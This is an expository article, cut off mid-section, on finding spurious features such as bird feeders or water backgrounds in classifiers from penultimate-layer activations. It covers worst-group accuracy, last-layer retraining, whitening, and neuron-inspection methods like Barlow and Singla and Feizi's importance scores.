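# Detecting spurious features without human labels from a trained network's penultimate layer

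## What is a spurious feature, and what does it mean to detect one without supervision?

A spurious feature is something that accompanies a class in a classifier's training data and that the classifier uses to identify the class, even though it isn't part of what defines the class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of bird feeders in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of the training images for "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15 per cent. The researchers collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in the frame that four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some showed bees on the feeder, so the classifiers could have correctly answered "bee", which is also an ImageNet class. Because the researchers kept only pictures that all four classifiers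 got wrong, the collection shows that the failure exists and that several models share it, but not how often feeders cause it.

Researchers can look for such features in the network's penultimate layer, whose activations the last layer turns into class scores. The first methods to do this showed people what a part of the layer responds to and asked them whether it belonged to the object. Later methods try to identify spurious features without these human judgments.

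### Core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it. In the paper's example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". Both definitions are about objects and photographs and don't refer to a model.

Neuhaus and colleagues define spurious features partly by how the classifier uses them. Let $C_k$ be the set of images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of images that contain some feature, such as a feeder. The feature is correlated with the class if it often occurs with the class object but also occurs without it, so that both $C_k \cap S$ and $S \setminus C_k$ contain images. It becomes spurious if the classifier learns to use it as evidence for the class, and harmful if it triggers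 the prediction when no class object is present, as the feeder does.

The narrower usage, in which a feature counts as spurious only if the model relies on it, suits inspecting a trained network because activations carry information about what the network responds to, not about correlations it ignored. It also fits the point in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) that spurious features in a dataset do no harm as long as the model does not use them for classification. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes the same distinction, using "spurious correlation" for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on it.

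Which features define a class depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. If the goal is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, the lake behind it is spurious. If the goal is to classify by habitat, the lake becomes relevant and the bird's features become spurious, even though the photographs and their statistics are the same.

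*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reports a similar looseness in 65 research papers, very few of which relied on a formal causal definition. One of its cases is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Bell and Wang distinguish four grounds for objecting to this feature. One can object that the token has nothing to do with lungs (relevance), that the rule will fail at a new hospital (generalizability), that no physician would diagnose this way (human-likeness), or that patients could come to harm (harmfulness). These grounds often apply to the same feature, but they need not, and a method for finding spurious features has to start with one of them as its criterion.

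### Predictive in one distribution, useless in another

A spurious attribute predicts the class in the training data, which is why the classifier learned it. The literature nonetheless often calls such an attribute "non-predictive" of the class, and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its formal definition. Elsewhere, the same survey describes features that are predictive in the training distribution but no longer correlate with the label in the test distribution. A definition that uses "non-predictive" therefore needs to specify the distribution.

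The Waterbirds dataset gives a precise example of a spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95 per cent of the landbirds have land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

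A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water gets 95 per cent of the training images right, but 50 per cent of the test images. Both sets contain the same kinds of lakes and forests and differ only in how often each background appears with each bird. A non-predictive region is a part of the input that does not determine the true class, however well it correlates with the class in the training data.

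Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of these correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds being more often on water. Others come from how the data were collected, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry one photographer's signature. Steinmann and colleagues also object that the definition of Ye and colleagues leaves out correlations with a coefficient of one. This matters for detection because if every waterbird picture carried the signature and no landbird picture did, no training example would separate the bird from the signature, and the labels would not show which was the intended cue.

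### The classifier in two parts

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier. The feature extractor is nearly the whole network, and it turns an input $x$ into a list of $D$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, which are the activations of the penultimate layer. This list is the representation of the input, and each position in it is a neuron (Singla and Feizi say "neural feature"). In ResNet-50, an image network that many of these experiments use, $D$ is 2,048.

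The last layer holds one weight per neuron for every class, plus a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$. It computes

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k .$$

The result $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, its score before a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Each product $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to the logit of class $k$.

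Suppose one neuron responds to wings and another to feeders. On a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, the wing neuron has activation 2 and weight 1.5 for "hummingbird", so it contributes 3. The feeder neuron has activation 4 and weight 1, so it contributes 4. If we ignore the other neurons and the constant, the logit is 7. Without the bird, the logit drops to 4, and the classifier still predicts "hummingbird" if every other class scores below 4. Real neurons seldom respond to just one feature, but their contributions add up in the same way.

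### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network to reduce its average loss on the training set. Developers then measure accuracy on held-out images, which usually come from the same collection. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation and overstates how well the model will generalise. The hummingbird error is also hard to catch because ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include bird feeders, so its test set has few images that would trigger the mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot reveal an error of this type, and that people are likely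 to notice it only after deployment.

If someone already knows the spurious attribute, there is a direct remedy, which is to split the test set by it. A group label records a sample's class together with its spurious attribute, for instance "waterbird on land". Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

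$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}(f, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ is the set of test samples in group $g$.

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a large set of celebrity faces, where the classifier distinguishes blond from dark hair and gender is the spurious attribute. The imbalance was already in the photographs, rather than created by pasting images together. The table shows the make-up of both datasets and the results of standard training from two papers.

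| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class | waterbird or landbird | blond or dark hair |
| Spurious attribute | water or land background | male or female |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Smallest training group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men |
| Average / worst-group accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| Average / worst-group accuracy, Zheng and colleagues | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.6% / 47.2% |

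The Waterbirds test set is balanced, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their share of the training set before averaging. The 97.3 per cent average therefore estimates the accuracy a developer would measure on an ordinary test split, which would have the same correlations as the training set.

Having only 56 waterbirds on land is part of the problem, but probably not all of it. If those 56 are 5 per cent of the waterbirds, the training set has roughly 1,100 waterbirds, and a classifier that used only the bird could learn from all of them. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues also correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training images in every group, but still failed on new images from the rare groups.

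Worst-group accuracy also depends a good deal on how the network is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7 per cent. A method's gain has to be measured against standard training in the same paper, because baselines can differ by more than ten points between papers.

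The spurious features in the two datasets also differ in how easily a heatmap can show them. A lake occupies one region of the picture, so a heatmap can highlight it, but gender is spread over the whole face. Singla and Feizi concede that their approach may not work for such non-spatial signals.

### Four kinds of supervision

Any classifier of this type already needs class labels, so a method that uses only those requires no extra labeling. Group labels require much more work, because someone has to think of the spurious attribute first and then record it for each sample. Delzer and Bender note that many correction methods assume these labels are available, although practitioners rarely have them. They ran such methods with both the true group labels and labels from SpRAy, a technique that clusters heatmaps of what the model relied on, and found that SpRAy performed poorly when features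 were complex or the smallest groups were very small.

Region masks mark the core or spurious parts of an image pixel by pixel. A researcher can use them to corrupt only the background and measure how much accuracy falls, but drawing them by hand for a dataset the size of ImageNet is very expensive.

Of the kinds of human input, judging a neuron takes the least effort. A person looks at the few images that activate the neuron most strongly and decides whether it responds to the object or to something else in the image. One judgement can cover many images, and nobody has to guess the feature in advance. Singla and Feizi worked this way, and Neuhaus and colleagues did much the same with combinations of neurons.

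Zheng and colleagues call a method supervised if the training data have group labels, semi-supervised if only a held-out set does, and unsupervised if neither does. A method could therefore count as unsupervised even if a person inspected every neuron in the network. We need a stricter definition to ask whether detection can do without human labels. Unsupervised detection may use class labels, including those of held-out images, but not group labels, region masks or human judgements about neurons. These limits apply only to finding the feature, since measuring worst-group accuracy afterwards requires group labels on the test set. Some cases are borderline, such as *SpurLens* (2025), which uses GPT-4 to propose candidate features and then judge whether each is part of the class.

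### Detection and mitigation

Detecting a spurious feature means identifying a neuron, a region of the image or a set of samples and claiming that the model uses it even though it does not define the class. Mitigation changes the model so that it relies on the feature less. Papers often do both, and readers can easily mistake success at one for success at the other.

Sagawa and colleagues mitigate a spurious feature without detecting it. Their method, group DRO, trains the network on its worst group's loss instead of the average loss. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 21.3 per cent for standard training under the same penalty. But the researchers had specified the spurious attribute in advance. Neuhaus and colleagues treat detection and mitigation as separate steps. People identify the spurious features, and a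 procedure called SpuFix then removes those features' positive contributions to the logit, with no retraining and no further labels.

NeuronTune is harder to classify. It selects neurons without group labels, silences them and retrains the last layer, and worst-group accuracy rises. Zheng and colleagues do not claim to have separated spurious neurons from core ones, which they consider inherently difficult because features in deep networks are so entangled. A silenced neuron may respond to both spurious and core features, so the higher accuracy is good evidence that the silencing helped but much weaker evidence of what the neuron responded to.

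## Why can the penultimate layer reveal non-predictive regions of the input?

A bird feeder in a picture can raise the score for "hummingbird" only by changing the activations of the penultimate layer, because the last layer receives no other input. The score is a weighted sum of those activations, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each neuron adds. In many image networks, each activation is an average over positions in the picture, so the researcher can also trace a neuron's activation back to a region.

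### An exact sum

The logit of class $k$ is exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions plus a constant, $f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$. Setting neuron $j$ to zero therefore lowers the logit by $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, whatever the other neurons' activations are.

Earlier layers don't allow such a split, because nonlinear steps lie between them and the logit. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 3)$ from two earlier neurons. If $a$ and $b$ are both 2, the output is 1, and setting either one to zero reduces it to 0. Each earlier neuron seems to account for the whole output, so their effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. Researchers can still estimate contributions at such a layer, but they have to choose a rule for dividing joint effects, and different rules give different answers.

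Another option is to fit a new linear classifier to the earlier activations. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) builds on Head2Toe, which joins the feature maps of the intermediate layers and trains one linear classifier on them. The new classifier's scores are again exact sums, but they are not the scores of the network the researcher set out to inspect.

The split also fails after the logits, because the final step computes each class's probability from all the logits. A neuron's effect on the probability of "hummingbird" therefore depends on the logits of the other classes.

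In this invented example, the class "hummingbird" depends on two neurons, a plumage neuron with weight 1.2 and a feeder neuron with weight 1.0. The constant is zero.

| Invented image | Plumage activation | Feeder activation | Plumage contribution | Feeder contribution | "Hummingbird" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Hummingbird alone | 2.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
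| Bee at a feeder | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 3.12 |

If the logit for "bee" on the last image is 2.5, the classifier answers "hummingbird", which has a logit of 3.12. The feeder contributes 3.0 of that 3.12, so we can see from the sum that it caused the mistake. We can also see the feeder's contribution on the first image, where the answer is correct and the accuracy score therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

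A large contribution to one logit doesn't by itself decide the prediction, since the classifier compares logits. The quantity that separates hummingbird ($h$) from bee ($e$) is

$$f_h(x) - f_e(x) = \sum_{j} (w_{hj} - w_{ej})\,\phi_j(x) + (b_h - b_e).$$

Suppose the feeder neuron also has a weight of 0.5 for "bee". This is plausible because, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, parts of hummingbird feeders mimic flowers, which often appear in pictures of bees. The feeder then contributes 1.5 of the 2.5 in the "bee" logit, so it favors "hummingbird" over "bee" by 1.5 instead of 3.0. It still causes the error, because without it the logits would be 0.12 for "hummingbird" and 1.0 for "bee". But a neuron with equal weights for both classes could contribute heavily to each logit without affecting the choice between them.

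### From a neuron to a region

Many convolutional networks, ResNet-50 among them, end in global average pooling. Just before that step the network holds a small grid of values for each neuron, called a feature map, and pooling replaces each grid by its mean. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7. If $A_j(u)$ is the value of neuron $j$'s map in cell $u$, then

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{u} A_j(u).$$

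In the invented example, the feeder neuron's activation of 3.0 could come from seven cells with the value 21 and 42 cells with the value 0. If the seven cells lie where the feeder is, the grid shows that the activation came from the feeder. To compare the grid with the photograph, the researcher enlarges it to the size of the image, filling in values between the cells, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The result is an activation map. Singla and Feizi use these maps as soft masks, which give each pixel a degree of membership in the region instead of a yes or no.

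Putting the average into the formula for the logit gives

$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{u} \Big( \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,A_j(u) \Big) + b_k .$$

The expression in brackets is a map for the whole class, called a class activation map. It divides the same logit by position instead of by neuron. Suppose the plumage neuron has the value 14 in seven other cells, which gives its activation of 2.0. Each feeder cell on the class map then has the value 21 and each bird cell 16.8, and the average over all 49 cells is 5.4, the logit from the table. The map of a single neuron is often more useful for finding spurious features, because the class map merges bird and feeder into one bright area.

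Neuhaus and colleagues make their heatmaps with GradCAM, which weights each feature map by the average gradient of a chosen score. When the score is a logit and the network ends in average pooling, that gradient is $w_{kj}/49$ in every cell, so GradCAM gives the class activation map up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. Unlike the class activation map, GradCAM also works for other scores, such as a combination of neurons.

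The arithmetic is exact for the grid cells, but matching a cell to the pixels beneath it is only approximate. Each cell nominally covers 32 by 32 pixels, but its value depends on a much wider area, called its receptive field. In the last block of ResNet-50, this field is wider than the image. A high value in a cell over the bird may therefore depend partly on something at the edge of the image, and the heatmap would still be bright over the bird.

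Heatmaps can also be ambiguous when objects overlap. Singla and Feizi show a photograph of a cougar behind wires in which the bright area covers both. When they altered the image to increase the neuron's activation, the wires became more prominent, which showed that the neuron was responding to the wires. This technique gives legible results only with robust models.

In a vision transformer, the logit is still an exact weighted sum of penultimate-layer values, but those values are harder to trace to regions of the image. The network cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between all the tokens at every layer. Many vision transformers classify the image from one extra token that belongs to no patch, so none of the values in the sum is the mean of a grid. Others average the patch tokens, so the derivation still holds mathematically,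 but by then each token also carries information from the rest of the image.

Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem when they transferred SpuFix, their procedure for removing spurious contributions, to transformers. They looked for directions in the new network's penultimate layer whose values rose and fell with those of the known spurious features over the same training images. This required no map, and the correction still worked.

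### Why spurious information reaches the last layer

If two images have the same representation, they have the same logits. So if deleting a feeder from a photograph changes a class score, the deletion must also change the representation. Whatever the model uses is therefore present in the penultimate layer, although it may be spread over many neurons.

Standard training does little to make a network discard a spurious cue. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains, a model trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels but no explanation of what defines either kind of bird. Using the background lowers the loss if it helps predict the label, and training tends to favour the background when it is easier to learn than the bird.

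The penultimate layer can also contain a spurious feature that does no visible harm. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. They chose the training images so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In one setting, about 60 per cent of the images followed this pattern. The network trained in that setting did slightly better on unbiased test images than one trained without the bias, but its representations were somewhat more alike for shapes in similar positions. This similarity was absent in the network trained without the bias.

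In the same experiment, the six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares and did not reveal the position bias. But of six images with a logit near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, where the training squares had usually been. O'Mahony and colleagues ranked these images by a logit, not by a penultimate neuron, but someone who looks only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly could miss a bias in the same way.

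Neural collapse could in principle erase this information. It occurs when long training makes the representations of all training images in a class converge on their mean. If the collapse were complete, training images of hummingbirds with and without a feeder would have identical representations at this layer.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested for it on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They compared the spread within classes to the spread between class means, using the measure

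$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_R$ the covariance between class means, $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. Full collapse would bring the measure to zero. It fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed fairly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

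Hill and colleagues seem to have measured ResNet-50's feature maps before pooling, since they list 100,352 values per image, which equals 2,048 times 49. This weakens the result a little, because part of the variation they found may concern where things are in the picture, and averaging would remove that part.

### Last-layer retraining as evidence

The argument so far implies only that the penultimate layer contains the features a model uses. A network that classified birds by background alone might have learned nothing about the birds themselves, and its penultimate layer would then have no core features to compare with the spurious ones. It takes experiments to determine whether core features are also present.

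Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, answered this question with a method called deep feature reweighting. They first trained a network in the standard way on the imbalanced data. Then they froze everything up to the penultimate layer and replaced the last layer with a logistic regression, fitted on held-out data with groups of equal size and a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. On Waterbirds, they fitted the new layer on about 500 images, with 2,048 neurons as inputs, and averaged the weights from ten random balanced subsets to reduce the effect of chance.

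The frozen part of the network doesn't change during retraining, so if the retrained classifier recognises waterbirds on land, the representation must already have contained the information it needs, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, standard training | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
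| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic group. The gains are smaller on these two datasets than on the image datasets. Average accuracy fell on every dataset, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that works for most of the data.

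Another experiment changed the images instead of the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95 per cent correlation between bird type and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent on test images with backgrounds and 93.7 per cent on the same birds against plain grey. For a network trained with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, removing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds outweighed the bird features in their predictions.

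The logits support this reading. For each test image, the researchers also ran the network on the bird alone and on the background alone, and the sum of these two logits was close to the logit for the complete image. This means that the earlier layers processed bird and background almost independently. It is an empirical finding about this network on this dataset, since the formula for the last layer adds up neurons rather than objects and so doesn't guarantee the result. Waterbirds is a favourable case because its images were made by pasting a bird onto a background.

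It is less clear how much of this knowledge came from the spurious training data, because the Waterbirds and CelebA networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet network that had not trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer, and reached 88.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group. When they instead trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9 to only 53.9 per cent. The bird features used on Waterbirds therefore seem to come largely from ImageNet.

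CelebA gives better evidence. The network trained from scratch rose from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent, while ImageNet features alone reached 73.1 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference between the two datasets to Waterbirds' much smaller training set.

They also built a harder test without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a more difficult image in its bottom half, either a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half defined the class, and the easy digit on top was the spurious feature. When the top digit always matched the class in training, the networks did not use the bottom half to predict the class and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A new last layer could still tell the 7s from the 9s with 99 per cent accuracy.

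A network that has learned only to tell 0 from 1 may have features that happen to suit other digits, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained one for comparison and fitted a last layer for the bottom half. It reached 92 per cent on 7s and 9s, less than the original network, which had therefore learned something more. For clothes and vehicles, however, the comparison network did about as well as the original, with 61.4 per cent on cars and trucks, so there is no good evidence that the network learned those core features when the correlation was perfect. When the correlation was 99 or 95 per cent, the original networks did better in all three cases.

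Retraining only the last layer has limits on ImageNet too. When an object's texture and shape conflict, standard networks often classify it by texture, and ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4 per cent of such cases. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

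*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare representations from different training methods. Features from standard training were highly competitive with those from methods that use group labels to resist spurious correlations. Architecture and pretraining had a large effect, which fits the Waterbirds results above.

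Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and were more sceptical. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Better worst-group accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that the penultimate layer contains core information than that the retrained last layer has stopped using other information.

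By 2025 researchers had also found that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself had some benefit. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out data to the network with standard training.

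Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the earlier successes to hidden improvements in balance. One method, for instance, gives more weight to held-out samples that the model gets wrong, many of which belong to minority groups.

This result is consistent with the penultimate layer containing core information. After the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy was very similar to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance, most clearly on CivilComments, so the representations learned from imbalanced data had lost little. But the result matters for unsupervised detection because, although the representation contains the core features, the last layer learned to prefer them only when the data or the sample weights gave the minority groups more influence.

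Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found a partial exception that needs no group labels. They first explained why a last layer overweights spurious features. Training usually favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty on their squares or through the way the optimiser works. In their synthetic data, the core feature takes values around 1 and −1 and the spurious one around 5 and −5. A score of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core feature, which has a square of $1^2 = 1$, but only a weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature, which has a square of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The preference for small weights therefore leads the classifier to rely on the feature that varies more.

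Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and rotating the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. On Waterbirds, whitening the penultimate activations before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Accuracy also improved significantly on CelebA but did not change significantly on MultiNLI.

Whitening can't add information, because one can undo it and recover the original activations. The better classifier was therefore already available as another set of weights on the same neurons, so this result independently supports Kirichenko and colleagues' account of Waterbirds and CelebA. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes high-variance features are the spurious ones. A core feature can also have high variance, so the method is not yet a way to detect spurious features.

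### Use and legitimacy

The sum doesn't distinguish core neurons from spurious ones. In the invented example, the plumage contributes 2.4 and the feeder 3.0, and both numbers come from multiplying the neuron's activation by its weight. We added the labels "plumage" and "feeder" ourselves. Someone who knew only the weights and activations could tell that the classifier uses both neurons, but not that one of them responds to something other than the bird.

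Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, training networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. At 95 per cent correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent on complete images and 93.1 per cent on backgrounds without birds, so the bird misled the networks. The map of a neuron that responds to ducks would highlight the same duck in either task.

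Even within one task, it can be hard to tell spurious features from valid ones. MultiNLI's users treat negation words as spurious, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that a model may need those words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A large contribution from "never" could then be a shortcut for one pair of sentences and valid evidence for the next. The criterion for telling them apart has to come from outside the sum of contributions, and the first researchers to search ImageNet classifiers in this way got it by asking people.

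## How did Singla and Feizi use neurons with few human labels?

Singla and Feizi asked people to judge neurons and applied each judgement to many images. Two earlier methods also involved showing people what penultimate-layer neurons respond to. Singla and Feizi saw weaknesses in both and tried to avoid them.

### Barlow and the model's errors

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, introduced Barlow, a method that finds neurons whose activations help predict a model's errors. It takes all images with a given class label and marks each as a success or a failure. It then ranks the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the model fails. A small decision tree uses the activations of the top 20 neurons to divide the images into clusters, and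 the clusters with many errors are the failure modes.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9 per cent of ImageNet's training images of purses. Among the purse images with a low activation on one neuron, the error rate was 41.8 per cent, and these images accounted for 64 per cent of the purse errors. Heatmaps showed that the neuron responds to buckles, so the model misclassifies purses more often when they lack one.

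Barlow can also group images by the model's prediction. The ResNet-50's predictions of "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, were wrong 20.9 per cent of the time overall, but 31.8 per cent of the time when a neuron that responds to dog collars had a low activation.

People using Barlow decide which of these features are spurious. Singla and colleagues regard the buckle as a genuine feature of purses that the model overemphasises. In their study with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, one participant recognised a neuron as a hair detector and objected to the model using it to identify seat belts.

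Singla and Feizi's objection to Barlow is that a model can be right for spurious reasons, and then there are no errors to learn from. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the errors themselves, which is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong. For purses, this limit is 0.89 bits. For proboscis monkeys, where a standard ResNet-50 gets 98.2 per cent of the training images right, it is 0.13 bits, and any ranking of neurons would rest on about 23 mistakes among some 1,300 images. For a class without errors the limit is zero, so all neurons would tie. Yet when Singla and Feizi added noise to a region that workers had judged not to be part of the monkey, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points.

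### Wong and colleagues' sparse last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used a method that doesn't depend on errors. They kept a trained network up to its penultimate layer and fitted a new last layer with few nonzero weights, by minimising

$$L(\beta) + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

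$\beta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss on the data, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ balances its two parts. The part with $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many of them to exactly zero. On ImageNet, the new layer used only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 neurons for each class, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

People can inspect the neurons because there are so few per class. Wong and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. For each neuron, the workers saw six images that strongly activated it, three from each of two classes. They said whether the images shared a visual pattern, described it, and judged whether it was part of each object or its surroundings. The researchers then tested some of these patterns by editing photographs. Adding a chain-link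 fence made the classifier with the sparse layer predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

The method also works for text, where researchers can look at the words that activate a neuron. Wong and colleagues applied it to models including Debiased-BERT, which had been trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence that a comment is toxic. They found that words for identity groups made up 43 per cent of the words displayed for neurons that detect non-toxic comments. When they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model with the sparse layer had classified correctly, it classified them as non-toxic 74.4 per cent of the time. Debiased-BERT with its original last layer did so 62.2 per cent of the time on the same altered comments, so the original model had the bias too.

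Singla and Feizi criticise the image study because workers saw no heatmaps, and pictures from two classes can have several things in common. They also write that the method can't analyse standard models. This seems too strong, since Wong and colleagues report results for standard ImageNet classifiers, though they acknowledge that images generated to maximise a neuron's activation are often hard to interpret for such models.

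### Why the neurons came from a robust model

Singla and Feizi took their neurons from a robust ResNet-50, which had learned to classify images correctly even after small adversarial changes. This kind of training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le 3} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner step searches within a distance of 3 from the image $x$ for the altered image $x'$ that gives the highest loss $\ell$. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss.

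A robust model makes the feature attack, which brought out the wires in the cougar photograph, more informative. Singla and Feizi used 25 steps, each changing the pixels in the direction that increases the neuron's activation fastest. In a standard network, changes that people can barely see are often enough to raise the activation, so the altered photograph reveals little. Singla and colleagues credit Engstrom and colleagues (2019) with showing that the same procedure produces recognisable visual attributes in robust models. This is plausibly because a robust model can't rely much on faint patterns, which an adversary could easily add or remove.

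Robust training lowers accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a robust ResNet-50 reached 61.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 74.0 per cent for the standard one. Singla and Feizi therefore used the robust model only to detect features, then tested whether more accurate standard models relied on them. They needed this second step because finding a feature in one network doesn't show that another network uses it.

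### Choosing five neurons per class

The robust ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi ranked them by an importance score, which is the neuron's mean activation times its weight for the class:

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\cdot\frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{x\in P_k}\phi_j(x).$$

$P_k$ is the set of training images that the robust model assigns to class $k$. The score is the neuron's average contribution to the logit, so it doesn't depend on whether the model makes errors.

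Suppose the classifier predicts "hummingbird" for all three invented images from the previous section. The plumage neuron contributes 2.4, 2.4 and 0.12, an average of 1.64. The feeder neuron contributes 3.0, 0 and 3.0, an average of 2.0, so it ranks first.

However, averaging favours common cues. If a feeder neuron contributes 3.0 whenever a feeder is visible, but only 15 per cent of the images contain one, its score is 0.45. Five neurons with smaller but more frequent contributions could then have higher scores, which would leave the feeder neuron off the list.

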